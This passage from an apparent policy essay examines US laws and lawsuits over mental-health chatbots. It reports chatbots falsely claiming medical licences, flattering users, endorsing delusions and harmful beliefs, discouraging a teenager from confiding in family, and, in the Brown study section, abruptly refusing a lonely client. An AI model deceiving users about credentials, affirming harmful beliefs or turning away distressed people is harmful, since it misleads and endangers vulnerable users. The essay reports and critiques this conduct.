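| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | Number of crisis referrals, on its website | Injured users, for actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap |

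All four require a procedure for recognising or responding to suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis line such as 988. Oregon goes furthest by requiring the company to use clinical best practices to decide what else the chatbot does if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Georgia and Washington extend the procedure to eating disorders, and Connecticut and Rhode Island to threats against other people.

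The right to sue probably matters more than the wording of the notices. Mitrani points out in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the statute does not expressly let individuals sue, so a New York user whose chatbot ignored a suicidal message has to rely on the attorney general to act. A Californian can sue without proving a large financial loss.

The two states that began this approach have already moved beyond it for children. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), a California act of September 2026 will require companies to check users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Companies that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new chatbot and submit to independent audits. Most of these duties begin in July 2027. In October, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, including flattery and claims to have emotions (ABC News,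 *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that some of the categories are vague enough to complicate enforcement. Legislators in both states evidently concluded that notices and hotline numbers were not enough for children. California's risk assessments and outside audits look more like conditions for a licence than like disclosure.

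### How lawsuits could replace a licensing board

A licensing board sets standards, investigates complaints and punishes bad practice. Supporters of liability think courts can do most of this. One example would be a case in which a chatbot praises a user with an eating disorder for skipping meals, and the user ends up in hospital.

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff would argue that the company owed her reasonable care, and that its failure to take that care caused her injury. Her lawyers could demand the chat logs, test results and staff emails about the risk. These records can reveal more than a licensing board's investigation, and other companies would learn from the judgment what reasonable care involves. If the company also broke a safety statute, such as a rule on crisis referrals, a court may treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence, or even as negligence in itself under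 the doctrine of negligence per se.

Product liability focuses on the chatbot instead of the company's conduct. An injured user could claim that the design was defective because a safer one was available, perhaps one that did not reward the model for agreeing with people. She could also claim that the company failed to warn her of a known danger. In many states she would not have to prove carelessness to win a design claim, but the company might argue that software is not a "product".

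Consumer protection law prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for people with eating disorders, the attorney general could seek penalties and an order to stop, often without proving that any particular user was hurt. DLA Piper's *A legislative and enforcement outlook for mental health chatbots* (2025) points out that attorneys general can already use this power without a new AI law.

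Settlements can be far larger than the fines in the therapy bans. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

Some plaintiffs use these suits to try to apply licensing rules to AI companies. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a young woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug. If that theory succeeds, companies could be held to licensing standards without having had a chance to obtain a licence.

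### Where the main lawsuits stand

Megan Garcia brought the best-known suit against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that a Character.AI persona had drawn him into an intense relationship and that he had told it he was considering suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and product liability. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

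The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A California court has since grouped the case with 11 others for joint handling before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases discussed in the motion to group the lawsuits. Five are wrongful death suits over people aged 16 to 48, and four rely on negligence per se. None of the grouped cases appears to have reached a verdict.

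Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, relatives allege that ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to end that suit. The claim may therefore continue, but this does not establish that its allegations are true.

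States have sued too. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, mainly under consumer protection law, and Pennsylvania followed with its medical licensing case. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit against the company. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it longer.

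OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Neither side's claims have been proven yet. If the states win, they will have held the maker of a general-purpose chatbot responsible for how the chatbot treats people in distress, which the therapy bans mostly do not attempt.

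Causation will be the hardest part to prove in many private suits. Suicidal people seek out chatbots because they are already suffering, and a family has to show that the conversation made a difference. A licensing board has an easier task, since it can discipline a therapist for grossly negligent treatment even if the client recovers.

### Does it help to tell users they are talking to AI?

Disclosure prevents one clear wrong, tricking someone into believing that a person is listening. There is less reason to think it stops people from relying on a chatbot. Participants in the Therabot trial had signed up to use a chatbot and still rated it about as highly as a therapist. In an MIT Media Lab study that StateScoop describes, participants knew they were using ChatGPT, yet those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The study cannot show that heavy use caused the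 loneliness.

An experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, published in 2024, found that labelling a reply as AI-written has some effect. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The experiment measured this feeling after a brief exchange, but not whether anyone followed the advice, came back the next night or put off seeing a doctor.

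The lawsuits offer a little more evidence, although single cases prove nothing about users in general. While Setzer was using Character.AI, it displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. If OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals for Adam Raine is accurate, it may help the company in court, but it also suggests that a hotline number may not be enough. California's yearly reports won't show whether referrals work, because companies must count the referrals they make but not how many people act on them.

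Defenders of disclosure could answer that informed consent has never required clients to become less attached to their therapists. An adult who knows that Ash is software and still finds it comforting has arguably made a reasonable choice. I find this persuasive for a stressed accountant, but not for a 14-year-old or for someone who has begun to believe that the chatbot is sending them coded messages.

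### Do lawsuits come too late?

Lawsuits often come too late for the person harmed. Garcia's case settled almost two years after her son's death, whereas Illinois can suspend a psychologist immediately if the danger is imminent. A court can also issue an urgent order, but someone first has to notice the problem and hire a lawyer.

Liability has a better record of protecting later users. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. Legislators and journalists were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Still, no licensing board or device regulator had made either company change anything by then.

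Harms that are harder to notice are a bigger problem for this approach. Suppose each serious failure does $200,000 of damage, but only 1 injured user in 50 sues and wins. The company then pays an average of $4,000 per failure and has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing each one. The share who sue could easily be lower in therapy, because someone whose depression lasts another year after months of pleasant but useless conversation will probably blame the depression. Public enforcement partly makes up for this, since an attorney general can act for many users at once.

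Liability also works only against companies that can pay. OpenAI and Google can, but a small start-up can close after a judgment and leave the plaintiffs with nothing. Legislators could require therapy apps to carry insurance, and insurers would then have their own reasons to ask how a chatbot had been tested before release.

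## When a chatbot claims to be a therapist or acts as one

Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that claims a licence it does not have. The disagreement is over a chatbot that makes no such claim but questions a depressed user, names the problem and sets exercises. Supporters of disclosure see little wrong with this if the user knows that the chatbot is software. Supporters of human-only therapy object to any chatbot doing this, while people who would license AI or regulate it as a device object mainly when the chatbot is untested. In court, it is much easier to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed a licence than that it acted as a therapist.

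### Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie"

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked a state court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the case began when an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account on Character.AI, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose one called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

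The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, the chatbot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed a medical education at Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

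By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The number of users was probably much smaller, since one person can come back many times.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title that implies authority to practise, or otherwise implying that authority. The petition relies mostly on the title "psychiatrist" and the false licence number. It treats the company as the unlicensed practitioner because the company let the character pose as a doctor when talking with the public. The law firm Cooley (2026) also sees this as the central issue in the case.

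The board does not have to show that anyone was hurt. As Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen note in their essay for The Hastings Center, the petition alleges no injury and does not argue that Emilie's replies were clinically wrong. If the court finds unlawful practice, the act requires the court to order the company to stop until it has a licence, which a chatbot company cannot get.

A user created the Emilie character, but the state sued only the company. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, asks whether licensing law makes a developer liable for what a user's character says. The company's best argument is that the user chose the character's title. It is harder to blame the user for the licence number, which the company's model presumably invented during the conversation.

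Character Technologies argues that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that a user who has been told this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character says. That argument would work better against a fraud suit, where the victim normally has to show reliance, than against the medical board, which can act without a victim.

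The point about fiction is stronger. Actors who play surgeons on television are not holding themselves out as surgeons, and "You are her patient" reads like the start of a role-play. The investigator had also made a character to talk with Emilie, so the company could say that both sides were role-playing. But people who really feel sad and empty use the site too. When one of them asks whether the character is licensed in their state, they may well be trying to find out whether the doctor's answers are still part of a role-play.

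The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and may soon have a new owner. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Pennsylvania is not seeking money, so its suit can have been only a small part of the cause. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its suit.

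An order against Character Technologies might achieve little, because it might not bind whoever buys the site. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that on 4 November the bankruptcy court approved rules for a sale. Pennsylvania and dozens of other states had already told the court that any sale must deal with chatbots posing as doctors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan. The auction, set for 1 December, was to include the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts.

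### Other chatbots with false credentials

In early 2025, more than a year before Pennsylvania sued, the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. It cited two lawsuits over teenagers who had talked with Character.AI personas presented as a psychologist or a licensed therapist. Such personas were still a concern in October 2026, when *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, described characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

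Characters on other role-play sites besides Character.AI have also claimed to be licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test that the news organisation Spotlight PA ran a month after the state sued. A reporter chose or created doctor characters, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed when tested the same way.

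The test shows that these chatbots can make such claims, but not how often they make them to users who haven't asked for a doctor. Replika's character first declined to give advice and suggested seeing a health care provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who does that knows the role was their own invention. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" is more worrying, because the character already existed and had more than 1,300 followers. It suggested that the reporter's symptoms could come from depression, asked about family history, claimed five years of practice and gave its licence number as "12345".

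Kindroid told Spotlight PA that a character set up as a physician makes up a licence number just as it would make up a patient history, without checking any register. That is probably how the technology works, and it is a good reason not to let such a character answer questions about its licence, since a frightened user cannot tell an invented number from a real one.

Some companies claim a professional title for their chatbots in their own marketing. Athni notes that Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, markets its platform as an AI doctor while stating that it is unlicensed, does not practise medicine and gives no medical advice. A company that does this benefits from the title while using disclaimers to avoid the duties that come with it.

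### What a disclaimer can do

Character.AI's disclaimer and Emilie's replies contradicted each other. The site stated that everything a character says "should be treated as fiction", according to Levy's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (2026). But when one person asked Emilie directly, it claimed to be a licensed doctor. Many users may well give more weight to the reply, because it is specific and comes when they want to know. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she isn't convinced disclaimers get through to users.

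A disclaimer should count for more when it accurately describes what the chatbot does, as when an app's terms rule out diagnosis and the chatbot declines to diagnose. If the chatbot diagnoses anyway, the terms mostly show that the company knew about the risk.

New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, in May 2026. Dechert reports that chatbot operators could not escape liability under the bill by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system. A company might still argue that this rule does not cover other notices, such as "this is fiction" or "this is not medical advice." The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. The bill was awaiting action in the Assembly when Dechert wrote.

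### Laws about the claim alone

California's AB 489 prohibits AI systems from using terms that falsely imply a health care licence. According to Athni, this includes letters such as MD or RN after a name, and interfaces that falsely suggest the user is talking to a licensed clinician. A chatbot called "Dr Calm", with a picture of a woman in a white coat, might break the law without mentioning a licence.

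Tennessee and Idaho passed narrower laws in the same week in spring 2026. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes both as prohibiting chatbots from representing themselves as "qualified mental health professionals". Athni's summary of the Tennessee act uses the word "licensed" instead. The difference could matter because a chatbot that claims ten years' experience treating trauma is claiming to be qualified even if it never mentions a licence. Tennessee treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, so a case would resemble false advertising more than unlicensed practice.

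Oregon's law covers only nursing titles. In Congress, a House bill called the CHATBOT Act would prohibit AI systems from impersonating licensed professionals nationwide.

These laws are easy to enforce, because a regulator can prove a violation with a screenshot, and easy to comply with, because an honest company can train its chatbot to deny having a licence. They also leave people free to use whatever support they find helpful. But they change only what the chatbot calls itself. Without its title and licence number, Emilie could still have told the same man that he sounded depressed and advised him what to do about it.

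### Will false credentials become rare?

Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen expect few more cases like Emilie. They regard blunt claims to a medical licence as design mistakes, which companies already had good reasons to fix before a lawsuit gave them another. If they are right, the easiest part of the law to enforce will soon apply to few cases, and regulators will have to argue about what chatbots do instead of what they call themselves.

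The Spotlight PA test supports this prediction for the big general-purpose assistants, which made no false claims. Avoiding such claims is harder for role-play sites because their product is a character that stays in role. Still, a site could make its characters break role on this subject, and Replika says it has "taken measures" in response to the concerns in Pennsylvania's suit. Some false claims will surely get through, because users have made more than 18 million characters on Character.AI alone. But they would probably occur in only a tiny share of people's conversations with AI about their mental health.

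It is hard to decide when one of those conversations becomes the practice of therapy, partly because the usual outward signs are missing. With a human therapist, a court can look at the appointment, the fee and the office. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen observe that a chatbot is always available, usually costs the same whatever people use it for, and lets them discuss homework and despair in the same window. This problem applies fully to ChatGPT but less to apps sold for mental health, whose marketing shows what the conversation is for.

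### One conversation under several laws

Suppose Dana tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has been crying at work since a break-up. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and that it is sorry she is going through it, which most people would call sympathy.

The chatbot then asks Dana how long she has felt this way, how she is sleeping and whether she still enjoys things. She says it has been a month, she wakes at four and she enjoys nothing. The chatbot makes an assessment when it tells her that these are common signs of depression and that hers sounds moderate.

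When Dana writes that she ruins every relationship, the chatbot asks her to list the evidence for and against that thought and then write a fairer version, which is a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy. It suggests that she do this every evening and tell it on Friday how it went. Before she logs off, Dana asks if she is talking to a real therapist, and the chatbot answers that it is an AI system and has no licence.

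The table gives a plausible reading of how each law would treat the three stages. Courts have not applied most of these definitions to a conversation like Dana's.

| Law | Sympathy | Assessment | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title laws in California, Tennessee and Idaho | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pennsylvania's ban on practising medicine | Very unlikely | Arguable, since the chatbot names an illness | Arguable, as treatment of that illness |
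| Illinois's psychologist licensing act | Very unlikely | Arguable, as evaluation or diagnosis | Arguable, as treatment |
| Illinois's 2025 therapy act, applied to the company | Weak case that comfort is a service to "improve" mental health | Stronger case, as a service to "diagnose" | Stronger case, as a service to "treat" |
| The same Illinois act, if Dana's therapist had set up the chatbot | Covered, because emotional support counts as therapeutic communication | Covered | Covered |
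| Nevada's ban on AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Nevada's answer would change if Dana had used an app built for therapy, even if every word had been the same.

None of the three stages is an obvious place to draw the line, but the most reasonable definition of practice for a chatbot seems to be individual assessment combined with tailored treatment, which is much of what people pay a therapist for. A chatbot would meet that definition if it asked Dana about her symptoms, reached a conclusion about her in particular and chose the exercise on that basis. Offering the exercise is not enough by itself, since Dana could find it in a self-help workbook that anyone may sell. A ban that began with sympathy would cover almost any assistant that responds kindly to bad news.

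The main difficulty with this definition is proving that a chatbot meets it. One transcript was enough to show that Emilie claimed a licence, but a state would probably need many conversations to show that a chatbot regularly assesses and treats people, because the same model can answer Dana differently on another night. The company holds most of the records.

The definition would also need an exception for safety. Asking Dana whether she has thought about killing herself is as clear an assessment as anything else in the conversation, but it is also the question a careful developer would most want the chatbot to ask. A law that treated every assessment as unlicensed practice would give companies a reason to leave that question out. Legislators could avoid this by exempting questions meant to determine whether someone needs urgent help, as long as the chatbot then directs anyone who needs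 it to that help.

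## Whether a chatbot can meet a therapist's legal and ethical duties

A human therapist who assessed Dana and set her exercises would have to explain the treatment, keep what she said private, break that confidence if she seriously threatened someone, and help her find other care if the work had to stop. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) offers the reasonable principle that the more a chatbot looks and works like a licensed therapist, the more people can expect it to meet the profession's ethical standards. But Utah wrote this guidance for therapists who recommend a chatbot to their own patients, so it sets no standards for a company that sells one directly to the public.

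Current products fall short on most of these duties, often for reasons other than technology. Some duties bind only licensed people, and a company could meet some of the others now if it chose to.

### Informed consent

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell clients, as early as feasible, about the nature and likely course of therapy, the fees, any involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality, and to give them a chance to ask questions. If a treatment has no generally recognised techniques yet, as seems to be the case for therapy from a language model, the psychologist must also explain that it is still developing and describe its risks and the alternatives.

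Most chatbot companies rely on terms of service, which may well contain some of this information. Courts often enforce such terms as contracts even when the user hasn't read them, but informed consent depends on whether the client understood. Illinois already refuses to accept general terms as consent when a clinician uses AI on recorded sessions. Many companies also state in their terms that the product is not therapy, and they can hardly use the same document to show that Dana consented to treatment.

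The Utah guidance sets a higher standard for therapists. They should explain a chatbot's benefits and risks, what data its provider collects and shares, and how they will monitor the conversations. They should also make sure the patient understands. The patient can refuse or withdraw at any time, but the provider may keep data it has already received if its agreement with the therapist allows that.

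A chatbot could handle much of informed consent better than a busy therapist. It could explain its limits in the user's own language, answer questions for an hour, ask the user to repeat the main points, and review them again after an update. The main obstacle is that companies want sign-up to be quick.

A company cannot disclose how often its chatbot does harm if nobody has measured it. It also cannot easily tell whether a user is able to consent, whereas a therapist would usually notice that a client was 14, drunk or manic. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from how they use it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that, over many days of testing, no account registered to an adult switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

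### Confidentiality and privilege

Confidentiality stops a therapist from volunteering what a client said, and privilege lets the client keep it out of court. Most consumer chat logs don't have either protection in the form that therapy does.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, applies to health plans, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them. If a psychologist gives a patient a chatbot, HIPAA generally covers the patient's messages, and the psychologist needs a contract with the vendor, called a business associate agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy advises therapists not to use a tool if its vendor refuses to sign one, and warns that a vendor's "HIPAA certification" is no substitute. HIPAA usually does not apply if the patient downloads the same chatbot independently.

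Other laws partly protect users' privacy. Utah restricts what mental health chatbots may do with users' data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook. Such enforcement works best when a company has made a clear promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

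The US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which involved an Illinois police officer's sessions with a licensed social worker. States have their own versions, with various exceptions. No court seems to have extended the privilege to a consumer chatbot, and the reasoning in *Jaffee* concerned licensed professionals. If Dana were in a lawsuit over her break-up, the other side would probably find her chats much easier to obtain than a psychologist's notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this difference in a 2025 interview and argued that conversations with AI should have similar protection.

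Governments already ask OpenAI for users' chats. In the second half of 2025, the company received 75 requests for the content of users' data and disclosed some in response to 62. Requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are tiny for a service with more than a billion weekly users, and nothing suggests that many of the requests concerned mental health. Still, a user who thinks of ChatGPT as a therapist could be badly surprised to learn that OpenAI may disclose their chats to a government.

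Only legislators or courts can create a privilege, but companies decide how much of each chat they keep and who can read it. A company could delete chats quickly, or encrypt them so that its own staff could not read them. Woebot told its users that no person was reading along. Under such a policy, nobody at the company finds out when a user describes a plan to kill their neighbour.

### The duty to warn

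In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court ruled that when a therapist knows, or should know by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This might mean warning the victim or calling the police. A dissenting judge feared that the duty would stop patients from confiding in therapists and so increase violence.

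State laws have since diverged. California has narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Illinois has a similar rule but also accepts an effort to have the patient hospitalised. Texas lets therapists alert the police or medical staff, but its supreme court refused in 1999 to make them liable for failing to warn a victim. A chatbot company with users in all three states would need to know where each user was to determine which rule to follow.

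The chatbot would also have to know who the user was. A therapist normally has a client's name, address and history, but a chatbot company may have only an email address and a rough location. The user could be writing fiction or using someone else's phone. If the user referred to the victim only as "my ex", the company would not know who that was. The chatbot could ask more questions, but a user who realised why it was asking could close the app.

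### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to refer a ChatGPT account to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had considered a referral (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had disagreed and urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

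On 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students. After the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counted it as the 38th case about the shooting in that court. The first of the province's eight claims relies on *Tarasoff*, which no court had applied to an AI company when Sharma wrote. OpenAI had not yet responded to the substance of any of these cases and argued that British Columbia was the right place to hear them.

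The province has a fair argument that OpenAI was closer to the psychologist in *Tarasoff* than a telephone company would be, because OpenAI's staff had read the messages and discussed the danger. But the *Tarasoff* duty arose from the therapist-patient relationship, and OpenAI was not treating anyone. The chat logs are not public, so it is unclear whether the user named a victim. If the user did not, a court that found OpenAI liable would be requiring more of a chatbot company than California's rule requires of a therapist.

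Another claim is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If the claim succeeds, a company that monitors for threats could face more liability than one that doesn't. Legislators could remove this incentive not to monitor by making some monitoring compulsory or by protecting companies that monitor in good faith.

### Whom OpenAI contacts now

OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before O'Leary's letter, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current process. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation. Mental health experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user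 has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It received fewer government requests for chat content in the whole first half of the year, so it may now contact the police about its users more often than governments request their chats.

OpenAI's published policy mentions the police only for danger to others. If an adult is suicidal, ChatGPT lists local crisis services, encourages the person to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. A therapist could also arrange an emergency assessment, against the client's wishes if necessary. In April, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify. This is a good compromise for people who set it up in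 advance.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted them if it closes the teenager's account over violence. When testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, no parent got an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. A therapist who heard the same things from a 14-year-old in a first session would not normally wait weeks to involve a parent.

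### Why most alerts would be wrong

Part of the difficulty is that real threats are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users pose a real threat, and that the company's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous users and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless users, or 9,999 people. Of its 10,089 alerts, only 90, or about 0.9%, are correct.

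Human review helps but does not solve the problem. If reviewers confirm 80% of the real threats and dismiss 98% of the false alarms, the company reports 72 dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones. Roughly a quarter of the reports are right, and the company fails to report 28 of the original 100 dangerous people. Without human review, the detector could flag only about 1 harmless user in 11,000 if half of its alerts were to be right.

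The same detector would do well where danger was common. If 100 of 1,000 people posed a threat, it would flag 90 of them and 9 others, so 91% of its alerts would be right. A therapist's client who has just named an intended victim is closer to this group. Therapists are not especially good at predicting violence, but they usually have to judge one person who has already given them a reason to worry.

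Real threats are presumably much rarer than 100 in a million. If only one user in a million were dangerous, the detector would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each threat it caught. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter are about one for every 5 million weekly users, which suggests that its threshold for referral is very high, even after it loosened its criteria. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, would be most useful if it included how many of these referrals proved justified.

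False alarms can do harm. A police visit can be frightening and sometimes dangerous for someone who is psychotic, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they would never act on. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that low reporting thresholds would also encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same logic would extend to emails and text messages. He would first require companies to publish their standards and the number of disclosures they make. If those standards seemed too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

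CIPPIC points out that banks do not choose their own thresholds for reporting suspected money laundering. A closer precedent is the US requirement that online services report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Legislators can therefore give a reporting duty to a firm instead of a licensed person. But threats are harder for a reviewer to recognise than illegal images, because a violent sentence may also be a joke or a line of dialogue. Geist's transparency rules therefore seem the better first step, with a legal threshold to follow once there are data to base it on.

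Therapists must also report suspected child abuse. The rule about images does not apply when a child tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her. A general requirement that companies report such conversations would raise the same numerical problem.

### The Brown University study

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study led by a team at Brown University, compared chatbots' behaviour with professional ethics codes. It followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote prompts telling language models to use cognitive behavioural therapy and tested them in 110 sessions by talking about their own problems. They refined the prompts as they went and discussed what they saw in 60 focus groups.

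The researchers then took 27 public transcripts of sessions between clients and human peer counsellors and had a model write the counsellor's replies instead. Three licensed psychologists assessed these simulated sessions. The team grouped the problems into 15 kinds of ethical violation under five themes.

| Theme | Kinds of violation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the client's context | 2 | Generic advice on self-worth for a client upset about breaking her family's rules |
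| Poor collaboration | 4 | Agreeing with a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born |
| Deceptive empathy | 2 | Telling a client "I see you" |
| Unfair discrimination | 3 | Flagging messages about female abusers but not similar ones about men |
| Poor safety and crisis handling | 4 | Turning away a distressed client without giving a crisis line |

The study is good evidence that prompting a model to follow a recognised therapy does not make it follow the profession's ethics. But because the study is qualitative, it shows what kinds of violation occur, not how common they are. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, and newer models may well avoid some of these mistakes. In the simulated sessions, the clients' messages were originally written in reply to a human, so the psychologists could not see how a client would have reacted to the model.

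Some of the 15 are also not violations in the ordinary sense. One is that users who know little about therapy are less able to correct a chatbot's mistakes. This is a risk to those users, but a therapist couldn't be disciplined for it. Another treats any phrase like "I understand" as deceptive because the model has no self that could understand. No chatbot could meet that standard, however well it treated people. The finding that chatbots agree with clients' harmful beliefs is more useful, because developers can test for this behavior and reduce it.

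### Scope and referral

Psychologists may practise only within their competence and must refer clients whose problems they cannot treat. A general-purpose chatbot has no defined area of competence, so it will discuss grief, anorexia and hearing voices with equal fluency.

Iftikhar and colleagues saw some chatbots fail to recognise that a problem was beyond them and carry on, while others ended the conversation as soon as a sensitive subject came up. In one simulated session, a client wrote that days like this were lonely and "too depressing", and the model replied that it was unable to help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One of the psychologists noted that the client had been describing rejection and that the chatbot had responded with further rejection.

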